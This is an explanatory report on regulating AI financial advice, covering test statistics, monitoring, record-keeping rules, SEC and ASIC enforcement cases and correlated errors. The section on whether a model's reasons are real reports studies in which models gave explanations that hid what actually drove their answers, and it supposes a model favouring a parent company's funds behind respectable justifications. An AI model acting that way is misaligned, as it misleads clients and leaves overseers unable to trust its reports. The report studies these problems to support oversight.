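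Most of these observations come from organisations that the FCA does not regulate. These made up 52 of the 67 respondents and included consultancies, technology companies and universities. Some of them might sell testing services, but any firm with access to a hosted model can check the points about varying outputs and invisible updates for itself.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If a firm can test only a sample of a model's answers, it needs to know how much evidence a good result provides. Suppose the model gives a bad answer to a proportion *p* of the questions it receives. The chance that one test finds no bad answer is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

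A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. The usual convention sets the limit where such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers per million at that rate |
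|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could be zero or just under 0.1%. At the higher rate, a service that answered a million questions would give nearly 1,000 bad answers.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. One bad answer in 3,000 tests therefore gives a bound of 0.16%, and a firm that expected one failure would need about 4,700 tests to show a rate below 0.1%. Good systems will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without one. To pass such models reliably, a regulator would have to allow some failures and require more tests.

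General-purpose assistants need many more tests. If a tester spreads 3,000 clean tests evenly over 20 domains, such as pensions, tenancy disputes and drug doses, each domain gets 150, and the bound for any one of them is 2%. To reach 0.1% in every domain, the tester needs 3,000 clean tests in each, or 60,000 in all. Each bound could also be wrong by chance, so for 95% confidence that all 20 hold together, a simple correction doubles the requirement to about 6,000 tests per domain, or 120,000 in all.

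A qualified reviewer who spends ten minutes marking each answer would need 500 hours for 3,000 tests and 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work, for 60,000. The firm may have to start again after a material update.

The acceptable failure rate is a matter of policy. Respondents asked the FCA whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was needed, and whether a model had to match people or be much better. In ASIC's 2018 review, human advisers gave advice that was likely to do serious harm in 10% of cases. If reviewers could apply the same standard to a model, about 30 tests without a failure would suggest that it did better than those advisers. But a model that fails 9% of the time would harm 90,000 of its first million clients, so the advisers' poor record doesn't justify stopping at 30 tests.

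### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* rule relies on four assumptions that are each easy to break: the tests are independent, they represent real use, reviewers mark them correctly, and the system stays the same.

Test cases aren't independent when a tester makes 3,000 of them by changing the names and amounts in 100 templates. If the model tends to get all the cases from a template right or all of them wrong, the tester has in effect run about 100 tests, and the bound is closer to 3% than 0.1%. Similarly, asking one question 30 times shows how much the answer to that question varies but little about other questions.

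Suppose 2% of real clients fail to mention large debts, and the model gives bad advice to 30% of them. Those clients alone bring the failure rate to 0.6%, or 6,000 bad answers in a million. If every client in the test set mentions their debts, the model could pass every test, and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate could still be six times too low. This mismatch between test clients and real ones is probably the most serious weakness, because the firm can only guess before launch how its clients will behave.

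Reviewers also miss some bad answers. If they miss one in five, the upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 apparently clean tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Firms will be tempted to save the 500 hours by using a second language model to mark the answers. That can work if people regularly check its marks, but if both models are wrong about a tax allowance in the same way, the second will pass every answer that contains the mistake.

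The bound also applies only to the version that the firm tested. A new table of fund charges affects a limited set of answers, so the firm might reasonably rerun only the tests that cover them. A new underlying model can change any answer, so it is safer to treat the old results as evidence about a different system. Changes to the firm's instructions fall between these two cases, and a seemingly trivial rewording may have a significant effect.

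Even if all the assumptions hold, the calculation treats every failure as equally serious. A thousand answers that misstate a small charge are a nuisance, but a thousand that persuade people to give up a guaranteed pension could ruin some of them. A firm can set a stricter limit for questions where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, though testing against that limit costs more.

### Scenario suites

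Firms can keep ASIC's basic idea of a test case but replace its fixed inputs and outputs. Each scenario describes a client instead of a set question. The client might be 58, hold a share fund, and owe £9,000 on credit cards that she will mention only if asked. The firm decides in advance what the model must do, such as ask about debts and wait for her answer before recommending anything, but doesn't prescribe the wording of its replies. The tester runs each scenario several times and treats a bad result on any run as a failure.

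The most useful scenarios often come from known mistakes. A British test suite should include Which?'s question with the wrong ISA allowance and any conversation that has led to a complaint. Many respondents also wanted the FCA to encourage adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail with misleading inputs or unusual market conditions. Testers should withhold some scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise improve the model's answers to those scenarios and little else.

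A test suite full of difficult clients finds faults quickly, but it does not represent ordinary use, so the firm cannot use the 3/*n* rule to turn its results into a failure rate for the public. To estimate that rate, the firm also needs a random sample of real or realistic conversations. Tests in which other software plays the client are cheap, but simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in the Bean study, so some of the testing has to involve members of the public.

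Some respondents thought consistently good results under live conditions might provide enough assurance, even if nobody could explain step by step how the model works. This seems reasonable for deciding whether to keep a service running, and people are judged in much the same way. It is less satisfactory for a client who wants to know why she received a particular recommendation. Relying on results also makes the quality of the test far more important than it was for Digital X.

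A firm can also reduce how much it has to test by using the language model only to interview the client and a decision tree to choose the portfolio. The firm can check the tree completely, so it needs to sample only how well the model turns the client's words into answers to the tree's questions. The client can catch some of the model's errors herself if the service shows her those answers before going further.

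### Monitoring after launch

Respondents told the FCA that a model can behave very differently in use than it did in testing, however well the firm tested it. The law firm Kennedys, in *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, advises firms to be able to show how they control changes and monitor for drift, errors and customer harm. ASIC's sampled human review is still the basis of this monitoring, but sampling is slow to detect a modest deterioration.

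Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day and qualified staff review 100 of them, chosen at random. Overnight, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The reviewers have a 39% chance of finding at least one bad answer on the first day and a 97% chance within a week, but by the end of that week the service has given about 350 bad answers. Finding one would not prove that the failure rate had risen, because at the old rate the reviewers would still find one about every ten days.

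Automatic checks are cruder but can cover every conversation. Besides the average share allocation, a firm can track what proportion of clients the service turns away and how often it recommends each product. The firm can also ask the model the same few hundred test questions every hour, which should reveal an unannounced update the same day if the update changes those answers much. The firm can use these measures to decide when a person should investigate, but they don't show that a particular client received good advice.

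### When to withdraw the system

Before launch, while no revenue is at stake, the firm should decide what will make it suspend the service. For a British pension service, one confirmed case of telling someone to give up guaranteed benefits might be enough to stop all advice on that subject. If answers to the hourly test questions change sharply, the firm might send clients to human advisers until the new version has passed the scenario suite. A rise in minor errors might justify extra review while the service continues.

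A firm that withdraws a model also needs a fallback. The obvious one is the previous version, though the provider may have retired it. The firm could also restrict the model to explaining products, or hand clients to staff if it still employs enough. Respondents suggested to the FCA that firms include AI failure in their business continuity tests, which would at least show whether the fallback exists.

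ASIC's suspension rule works for a defect such as a wrong number in a decision tree, but it needs some adaptation for language models. A model that gives one bad answer in 1,000 may have no single defect to fix, so on a strict reading a firm that suspended it could never start using it again. ASIC could resolve this by stating what failure rate it would accept for a given kind of advice, or by expecting the firm to narrow what the model may recommend until the remaining errors are minor. Neither approach would excuse the errors. The duty to act in a client's best interests applies to each client separately, so a firm that advised a million people could meet every testing expectation and still be liable to the 1,000 who received bad advice.

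## Records of what the system advised and why

If a client complains about an AI system's advice, records can prove what the system told her. They can also help reconstruct why it gave that answer and where the fault lay. Firms and regulators can use records for supervision, comparing many clients' files to find patterns that no single file would reveal.

A human adviser's file is a reasonably good record. It contains the letter the client received, and an investigator can question the adviser about anything the file leaves out. A firm that uses a language model can keep a complete transcript and still have little idea why the model wrote what it did.

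### What the law makes firms keep

In Australia, a legislative instrument (ASIC, 2024) requires a firm that gives personal advice to retail clients to keep records of the information it relied on, the advice, and the reasons why it would be reasonable to conclude that the advice was appropriate. If there was a conflict of interest, the firm must also record how it put the client first. It must be able to produce these records for seven years, even if it gives up its licence. According to the explanatory statement (ASIC, 2024), the instrument preserves the effect of an expiring order with minimal changes.

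Most of the duty does not apply when the firm does not have to give the client a Statement of Advice, the document that sets out a recommendation and its basis. In March 2025 the Australian Treasury published draft legislation to replace that document with a simpler "client advice record". Such a change would require ASIC to amend its instrument.

RG 255 adds records of the algorithm, including its design, test results and changes. Conventus Law (2016) gives the retention period for the design documents as seven years. Money Management reported that Decimal, which sold robo-advice software, read the guide as requiring firms to log all activity and to show exactly who did what whenever a person was involved. Decimal called this far stricter than the rules for traditional advisers. As a software vendor, it may have had reasons to exaggerate, but the distinction between human and automated work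 matters because a file marked "reviewed" does not show whether anyone read the advice.

The American rule, 204-2, is older, and MoFo's *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) lists a 1961 release among its sources. eCFR's *§ 275.204-2 Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* requires an SEC-registered adviser to keep the written communications it sends or receives about any recommendation or advice, which plainly covers a chat with a client.

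Two of the rule's provisions fit software badly. When a firm places an order for a client, its record must identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade, but a robo-adviser may have no such person. The rule requires a memorandum of reasons only when a firm recommends a specific security to ten or more people without saying why. For advice to one client, the firm must keep what it wrote but need not record its reasons.

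The SEC has not updated the rule for AI. In December 2025 it asked for comments on extending the existing requirements, which affect more than 15,900 advisers and take each about 185 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Adviser Records Roll On* (2025). In June 2025 it had withdrawn a proposal on predictive technology that would have made firms keep records of how they had checked their software for conflicts of interest.

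In Britain, how long a firm must keep records of its advice depends on the product. Most investment advice falls under rules derived from MiFID, an EU directive on investment services. For retail clients, the FCA's *COBS 9A.4 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records* requires firms to record the time and date of the advice, the investment recommended and the suitability report, which tells the client why the recommendation suits her. The FCA's *SYSC 9.1 General rules on record-keeping* requires records that let the regulator reconstruct each key stage of a transaction and see any later corrections, whatever technology the firm uses. For other advice, the FCA's *COBS 9.5 Record keeping and retention periods for suitability records* sets periods from three years to forever.

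| Advice | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Australia: personal advice to retail clients | 7 years from the day of the advice |
| United States: written communications about advice | 5 years from the end of the financial year of the last entry, the first two in the firm's office |
| UK: most investments | 5 years |
| UK: insurance-based investments | 5 years, or as long as the client relationship if longer |
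| UK: personal pensions and life policies | 5 years |
| UK: pension transfers and opt-outs | Indefinitely |
| UK: other advice outside the MiFID rules | 3 years |

British customers normally have at least six years to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a firm may lawfully delete a client's file before that time runs out. COBS 9.5 also lets a firm discard its suitability records if the client does not follow the advice. Such a client has usually lost nothing, so the records are seldom needed to prove a claim. But discarding them makes supervision harder, because clients may reject the worst recommendations for looking wrong, and supervisors might then have no record of them.

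### Shorter reports from June 2027

On 2 December 2026 the FCA published final rules to make narrower advice easier to give (*PS26/27*, 2026). The rules mostly take effect on 2 June 2027. Firms that advise on a single decision, such as how to invest some savings, will not need to review the client's whole finances (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, 2026).

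The suitability report can also be shorter. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* allows a firm to link to information and risk warnings it has already given the client instead of repeating them. In a complaint, the ombudsman will consider the report alongside that other material. A firm therefore needs a copy of each linked page as it stood on the day of the report, because the web address may lead to something different three years later.

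In *FCA's CP26/10 lets firms gather less* (2026), written while the rules were still a proposal, the wealth manager Mark Buck warned that gathering less information does not entitle a firm to assume more. He gave the example of a family that knows a client's wishes, which is different from the client stating them. AI assistants create a similar problem when they carry notes from one conversation to the next. The log should show whether a note such as "cautious investor" repeats what the client typed or records what the model inferred from her tone.

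### What a complete log contains

None of these duties expressly covers model versions or system instructions, the standing text a firm uses to tell the model how to behave. Australia's phrase "the information relied on" could cover much of what a model receives, but firms have to work out the details themselves. A complete log for the 58-year-old client who asked about Harbour Growth would contain the following.

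| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Her messages, uploaded files and any stored notes about her | To establish what the service knew about her |
| The exact model version and its settings | A general product name may cover several versions |
| The system instructions in force that day | They may have told the model to ask about debts, or to avoid the subject |
| The documents the service retrieved | An old fact sheet could explain a wrong figure for charges |
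| Tool calls, meaning requests to other software, and the results | A bank connection may have returned her card balance, or failed |
| The full answer as she saw it | A later filter may have removed a warning that the model wrote |
| Any human review, with the reviewer's name, time and changes | To distinguish real checking from a click |

Storing the records is cheap. If the log of each conversation takes 100 kilobytes, a service with 10,000 conversations a day accumulates about 2.6 terabytes in seven years, which fits on one hard drive. Getting the information to record is harder, since an outside provider may update its model without telling the firm.

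### Why asking again may give another answer

An investigator needs records because giving the model the same question again may not produce the same answer. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually picking one partly at random. Developers can often set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always takes the most likely option, but the answer can still change.

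The reason is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total would round to 101. Real chips keep far more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. That order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing at that moment. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the system produces, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

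Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked one open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that other users' requests no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers matched. The fix made the model slower, and a firm that rents a model over the internet cannot apply it itself.

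After three years, other changes make an answer harder to reproduce than rounding does. The provider may have retired the model, the fund will have a new fact sheet and the client's bank balance will have changed. If the old version is still available, rerunning a saved conversation 200 times can show how often the system makes a given mistake. Reruns cannot prove what the system told the client, so the firm has to keep the original answer.

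### Whether the model's reasons are the real ones

Investigators could also ask the model why it recommended the fund, or read the reasons it gave at the time. But the same model generates those reasons, and researchers have found that they can differ from the process that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

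Another Anthropic study, by Chen and colleagues (2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the test used exam questions rather than advice. Still, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that monitors generally detected more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. A firm should keep whatever reasoning it receives, which may be only the provider's summary, and treat it as a lead to check.

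Much of what the law requires depends little on knowing how the model arrived at its advice. Australia's instrument requires reasons why it would be reasonable to conclude that the advice was appropriate. A qualified person can test that justification against the client's circumstances without knowing what happened inside the model. Human advisers also write up their reasons after they have made up their minds.

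When the concern is a conflict of interest, the firm needs to know what caused the model's recommendations, not only whether they can be justified. Suppose the model favours funds run by the firm's parent company. Its output could include a respectable reason for every recommendation, and each recommendation might be defensible by itself. To detect the bias, the firm would have to swap the fund names in otherwise identical cases, or compare recommendations across thousands of clients.

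### A complaint three years later

Suppose the 58-year-old used an authorised British service in January 2027. It told her to move all £20,000 from Harbour Growth to Northgate World Tracker, and she did. She still owed £9,000 on her credit cards at 22%, which cost her about £2,000 a year in interest. In January 2030 she complains that the service knew about the cards and should have told her to pay them off. The firm replies that she never mentioned them.

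With a full log, an investigator finds that she mentioned the cards in a conversation a week earlier and that the service saved a note. On the day of the advice, the request for her notes failed, and the model gave its advice without them. The firm can search for every other client whose notes failed to load. If it still has access to the same model version, it can run the conversation 200 times with the note and 200 times without. If the model mentions the debts in 190 runs with the note but in only 40 without it, the missing note very probably mattered.

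A transcript of the January conversation alone would be misleading. It doesn't mention the cards, which appears to support the firm. It also shows that the service never asked about debts, so she might well win anyway, on the ground that an adviser should have asked. But nobody would learn that the firm had the information all along, or that other clients had the same problem.

With only her screenshot, the investigator has one reply, perhaps cropped and undated, and screenshots are easy to fake. Even a genuine one would not show whether she had asked for the best fund or told the service to ignore her debts. Other evidence, such as bank statements and the record of the trade, would help. The firm should have kept its file for five years, so the missing records would also count against it. In Australia, firms compensating groups of clients should fill gaps in their records with assumptions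 where that is possible and reasonable, particularly if they broke the record-keeping rules, according to a table in the regulator ASIC's *Attachment to REP 737* (2022).

If she had used a general-purpose assistant that was outside the regulatory perimeter, the provider would have had no duty to keep a record of the advice. The conversation might still be in her account, unless she had deleted it.

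### The case against keeping everything

A general-purpose assistant's records can be more sensitive than a financial adviser's file, because a person may tell the assistant about their illness, divorce and savings in the same week. A seven-year log of those conversations would attract thieves, and courts can demand it for purposes unrelated to advice. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The order to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

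Existing rules address part of this problem. The American rule lets firms replace some clients' names with codes and requires them to limit who can open electronic records. Codes help less with conversations, because someone who describes her job, town and illness may be easy to identify without her name. In Britain, people can ask a company to erase their data, but the company can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data.

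The most promising approach is to store different parts of the record separately. System instructions, model versions and fund documents contain little or nothing about the client and are the same for thousands of people, so a firm can keep them for years with almost no loss of privacy. Supervisors can do much of their work with coded samples. Only proof of what was said requires the client's own words, and she could keep those herself. The firm would keep a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, which would no longer match if she changed a single letter. But she might lose her copy, and the firm could not search it after discovering a fault.

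It also makes sense to keep full conversations only where the service gives regulated advice and to delete the rest quickly. This is simple for a bank's investment tool but harder for a general assistant, where one conversation can mix financial and medical matters. If a woman says that she starts chemotherapy in March and may have to stop work, her diagnosis is a good reason to keep her savings in cash, and under Australia's rule it would be part of the information relied on. If it were deleted, sensible advice would look overcautious. But if she expects the company to store the diagnosis for seven years, she may not mention it, and the assistant may then tell her to invest the money.

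## Discipline and redress when automated advice fails

When a firm's records show that its software gave bad advice, the regulator can punish or restrain the firm and the clients can seek compensation, but either can happen without the other. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) required a robo-adviser with about 80,000 clients to pay a $500,000 penalty, all of which went to the US Treasury.

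### The available sanctions

ASIC, the SEC and the FCA have similar sanctions, but they don't all have the same power to use them without a court.

| Sanction | ASIC | SEC | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Can add conditions to a licence | Can limit a firm's activities | Can restrict what a firm may do |
| Fines | Must ask a court for substantial penalties | Can agree them in a settlement, but must otherwise go to court in fraud cases | Sets them itself, though the firm can take the case to a tribunal |
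| Censure | A panel can reprimand an individual adviser | Can censure a firm or an individual | Can publish a statement of misconduct |
| Suspension | Can suspend a firm's licence | Can suspend a firm's registration for up to 12 months | Can suspend a firm's permission for up to 12 months |
| Ban on an individual | For a fixed period or permanently | For a fixed period or permanently | For a fixed period or indefinitely |
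| Cancellation | Can cancel a licence | Can revoke a registration | Can cancel a firm's permission |

The Supreme Court limited the SEC's power to impose fines in 2024, when it held in *SEC v Jarkesy* that people the agency accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial before they pay a civil penalty.

A single settlement can serve several purposes. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. About $52 million of this was disgorgement (profit the firms had to give up) with interest. The other $135 million was a penalty intended to deter Schwab and its competitors. The SEC also censured the firms, which put their misconduct on the public record. It did not stop them from offering the robo-adviser service, but it made them hire an independent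 consultant to help correct their disclosures and marketing.

Suspensions, bans and cancellations protect future clients by removing dangerous advisers from the market. ASIC's *Financial advice update* (2026) lists bans on human advisers ranging from three years to life. One adviser received a six-year ban for recommending that clients put most of their retirement savings into high-risk options in a single fund. ASIC found that she was inadequately trained and likely to break the law again.

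Cancelling a firm's licence can make it harder to compensate the clients it has already harmed. ASIC (2026) therefore kept Superfast's licence in effect for a year after cancelling it in February, solely to keep the firm within the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms.

### The SEC's cases against digital advisers

Two of the cases below concern tax-loss harvesting. When a fund falls in value, the software sells it so the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund to keep the portfolio much the same. The client loses the immediate tax benefit if she buys the same fund or a substantially identical one within 30 days of the sale. Tax authorities call this a wash sale.

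The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers, Wealthfront and Hedgeable, in December 2018 (SEC, 2018). It brought cases against Schwab in 2022 and Betterment in 2023 (*In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, 2023). In March 2024, it announced penalties against Delphia and Global Predictions for making false claims about their use of AI (SEC, 2024). All of these firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

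| Firm | What it told clients | What the SEC found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | It monitored every account to avoid wash sales | It did not, and at least 31% of accounts in the programme had some | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable, 2018 | Its clients' returns compared well with those of two rivals | It had counted under 4% of its accounts, which had above-average returns | $80,000 |
| Schwab, 2022 | A "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the share held in cash | The firm's revenue needs set it | $187 million |
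| Betterment, 2023 | Its software looked for tax losses daily | For over three years it looked every other trading day, and coding errors switched it off for some clients | $9 million |
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used client data to choose investments | It did not have the AI capabilities it claimed | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
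| Ally Invest, 2026 | Holding 30% in cash gave clients a useful buffer | The firm chose 30% partly to replace the fees it had given up | $500,000 |

The main legal duty in most of these cases was not to mislead clients. Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on clients, but the SEC has to prove only negligence. Delphia and Global Predictions also broke the rule against untrue statements in advertisements. The SEC also cited Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Betterment for failures in compliance policies and record-keeping. Betterment, for example, could not show which clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting at certain times.

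### Bad algorithms or bad disclosure

These cases mostly punish firms for misdescribing their software rather than for building it badly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) concerned software that allowed wash sales in some circumstances, such as when it rebalanced a portfolio or a client requested a trade. Wash sales amounted to about 2.3% of the tax losses the firm harvested from 2014 to 2016. Allowing them may have been a sensible compromise, and the SEC did not find otherwise. The SEC objected because Wealthfront's white paper promised monitoring that the firm had never programmed. With a more accurate white paper, Wealthfront could probably have run the same software lawfully.

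Schwab's portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, as Financial Advisor reported, and its affiliated bank earned money by lending that cash out. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. Schwab was charged with not telling clients, rather than with the quality of the portfolios. Ally's affiliates also benefited from clients' cash. Ally disclosed the conflict in August 2025, and the order seven months later did not require it to reduce the 30% allocation. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* notes that the order contained no finding of harm to investors.

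The SEC came closer to punishing a firm for a bad model in January 2025, in a case outside retail robo-advice. It charged two investment advisers in the Two Sigma group with a breach of fiduciary duty, because they knew of weaknesses in their investment models and did not take reasonable steps to deal with them. SEC (2025) reported that Two Sigma had repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and would pay $90 million in penalties. Because the charges concerned known vulnerabilities, the case doesn't establish that a firm is at fault whenever its model performs badly.

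More cases of that kind look unlikely for now. The law firm Stradley Ronon observes that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, rest on the duty to disclose conflicts of interest rather than on the broader view of fiduciary duty, which includes a duty of care.

Disclosure cases are easier to prove than cases about care. Investigators can compare a statement on a website with what the software did, whereas a case about care requires evidence of what a competent adviser's software would have done. Disclosure also lets informed clients accept a trade-off, such as holding more cash in return for paying no fee. But relying on disclosure could favor firms that give worse advice. If one company warns that its language model sometimes recommends unsuitable funds and another exaggerates the accuracy of a better model, the second is at greater risk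 of a disclosure case, although its clients get better advice.

*Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools* (ASIC, 2019) describes ASIC's review of the quality of advice in a sample of files from two online tools, one of which advised on setting up self-managed pension funds and using them to buy property. The tools had not asked enough about clients' circumstances, and some recommendations conflicted with the client's goals or with other recommendations from the same tool. ASIC also doubted that Lime could monitor the advice. Lime closed both tools voluntarily. ASIC's announcement told worried clients how to complain but mentioned no fine or compensation programme.

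In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's 2018 review of automated services looked at their quality. The regulator published its criticisms without naming the firms, so it did not use the censure or penalties available in formal enforcement.

### Applying the sanctions to a model

A regulator that wanted to discipline the model as well as the firm could easily adapt some of the sanctions used on human professionals. A licence condition could bar a model from discussing pension transfers, much as a medical board can restrict what a doctor does. The regulator could also censure a model by listing failed versions in a public register, which would warn other firms using them. It could not usefully fine a model, because a model has no money.

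Suspending an AI adviser would mean withdrawing a version of the model until a corrected version passes a test, whether that takes a day or a year. The suspension should not have a fixed length, because a person suspended for six months may reflect, study or find another career, but a model withdrawn for the same period would return with the same faults.

Retraining a model is the obvious equivalent of sending an adviser on a course. If a model keeps recommending shares to people with high-interest debts, its provider can train it on better answers. The firm can also correct the system instructions or add a separate check, which is often quicker. Before accepting the correction, the regulator should see results from new cases about debt and from a repeat of the wider test suite.

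A permanent ban is much harder to define. A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Developers often make a new version by training an old one further, so the new version may keep the fault that led to the ban. Renaming the product would evade a ban on its name, and a few minutes of extra training would evade a ban on one exact set of weights by changing them.

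The regulator could instead ban every descendant of the faulty model, but this would also block a version in which the problem had been fixed. It would miss a model with new weights that had been trained on the banned model's answers and repeated its mistakes. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the regulator might not know how many descendants exist.

A workable ban would cover a particular use, such as advice on pension transfers. It would apply to the faulty version, any later model built from it and any model trained on its answers. The ban would lift for a model once the firm applying to use it proved that the model no longer had the fault. A firm could still hide a model's origins, so the rule would depend on providers keeping honest development records.

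### Whether discipline needs someone who fears it

A common objection to licensing AI is that discipline makes advisers take more care because they fear losing their livelihood, and a model has no livelihood to lose. The usual reply is that the firm can lose its business, and that the firm decides how much to spend on testing, what the model may recommend and when to withdraw it.

The reply is right about who can be deterred, but the SEC's record gives limited evidence that deterrence works. A fine should deter a calculating firm if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the expected gain. If the $52 million that Schwab gave up was roughly what it had gained, its total payment was 3.6 times its gain. A firm expecting the same treatment would still expect to profit if it thought the chance of detection was below 28%.

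Ally's conduct is also discouraging. In June 2022 the SEC announced a $187 million settlement with Schwab over the same kind of undisclosed conflict in the same kind of account, but Ally did not correct its own disclosure until August 2025. The well-publicised penalty evidently did not prompt every competitor to check its own documents, though it may have deterred other firms.

Fines are weaker still against a start-up with little money, which may close before it pays. Sanctions on individuals help here. In 2011 Barr Rosenberg, co-founder of the investment manager AXA Rosenberg, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime bar from the securities industry. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* (2011) reports that he had learned of an error in his investment model's code and told others not to reveal it or fix it immediately.

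Deterrence depends on fear of punishment, but the other aims of discipline do not. Withdrawing a version of a model protects future clients whether or not the model can feel fear, and does so more reliably than banning a person, who may ignore the ban. Correction and compensation don't require the model to feel anything either.

Replacing people with software removes one safeguard, however. A human adviser told to push the parent company's fund may refuse because her own registration is at risk. At AXA Rosenberg, a senior executive argued for telling the chief executive about the coding error and later gave investigators substantial help, according to SEC (2012). An automated adviser will follow an instruction to favour a fund unless someone has built it to refuse, and the firm giving the instruction usually controls that design. Regulators therefore have more reason to protect whistleblowers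 among the engineers and compliance staff who remain.

### One error, many clients

A mistake in software can reach every client at once. Failures that occur together because they have a common cause are correlated errors.

Consider an Australian service with 10,000 clients, each of whom would lose A$2,000 from a particular mistake. In one version, the mistakes are independent and each client has a 1% chance of suffering one in a year. In the other, all clients depend on one rule, which has a 1% chance of being wrong that year. The expected loss is the same:

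10,000 × 0.01 × A$2,000 = A$200,000

With independent mistakes, about 100 clients lose money each year, and the total nearly always falls between A$160,000 and A$240,000. With the shared rule, nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the clients lose A$20 million. The standard deviation of the total loss, which measures how widely it varies around the average, is √*N* times larger when *N* clients share one rule, or 100 times larger here. A firm can pay for the independent mistakes out of its normal income, but the shared mistake could bankrupt it.

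Real errors usually fall between these extremes. The coding error at AXA Rosenberg affected more than 600 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses, which the SEC recovered for clients. Betterment had several smaller problems. Its switch from daily to alternate-day scanning cost about 25,000 clients $1.9 million in potential tax benefits. Undisclosed limits on clients who combined different portfolio strategies cost at least another $1 million. Two coding errors cost about 760 accounts $1.1 million.

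Human advice can be correlated too. Several of the advisers ASIC banned in 2026 had directed clients' retirement savings into the same two funds, Shield and First Guardian, and one had taken part in a high-volume advice business model. Software makes such concentration normal and can extend it across companies. A&O Shearman, summarising the Mills Review, warns that a change or failure in a widely used model could spread rapidly through firms and markets. A client who seeks a second opinion from another firm may get the same wrong answer if both firms use the same model.

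### Reporting the error

While a complaint about a human adviser may reveal one careless meeting, a complaint about software is a reason to search every account that used the same rule. Without such a search, errors can persist, as at Betterment, where both coding errors lasted more than two and a half years. The firm learned of each from an outside inquiry and fixed the code soon afterwards, but did much less for the clients already affected.

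For the first error, Betterment told clients that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, although it knew the problem had lasted nearly three years. It credited some of them a total of about $28,600. For the second, it credited about $9,000 to the clients of an outside adviser who had asked about the limits on combined portfolios. Other affected clients received nothing, and Betterment did not notify them because it had wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything.

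In Australia, the number of similar breaches helps determine whether a breach is significant enough to report to ASIC. A firm may therefore have to report even when each complaint looks minor, and it could miss this duty if it treats complaints as isolated events. Software should make it easier to find everyone affected, because the firm can list who received advice under the faulty rule. If the program is a decision tree, the firm can also run the corrected version on their old answers to estimate what each of them lost.

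### Insurance for a shared loss

ASIC expects firms that advise retail clients to hold professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims for poor service. The minimum cover is A$2 million for a firm with up to A$2 million in revenue from retail clients. For firms with more revenue from these clients, the minimum roughly equals that revenue, up to A$20 million.

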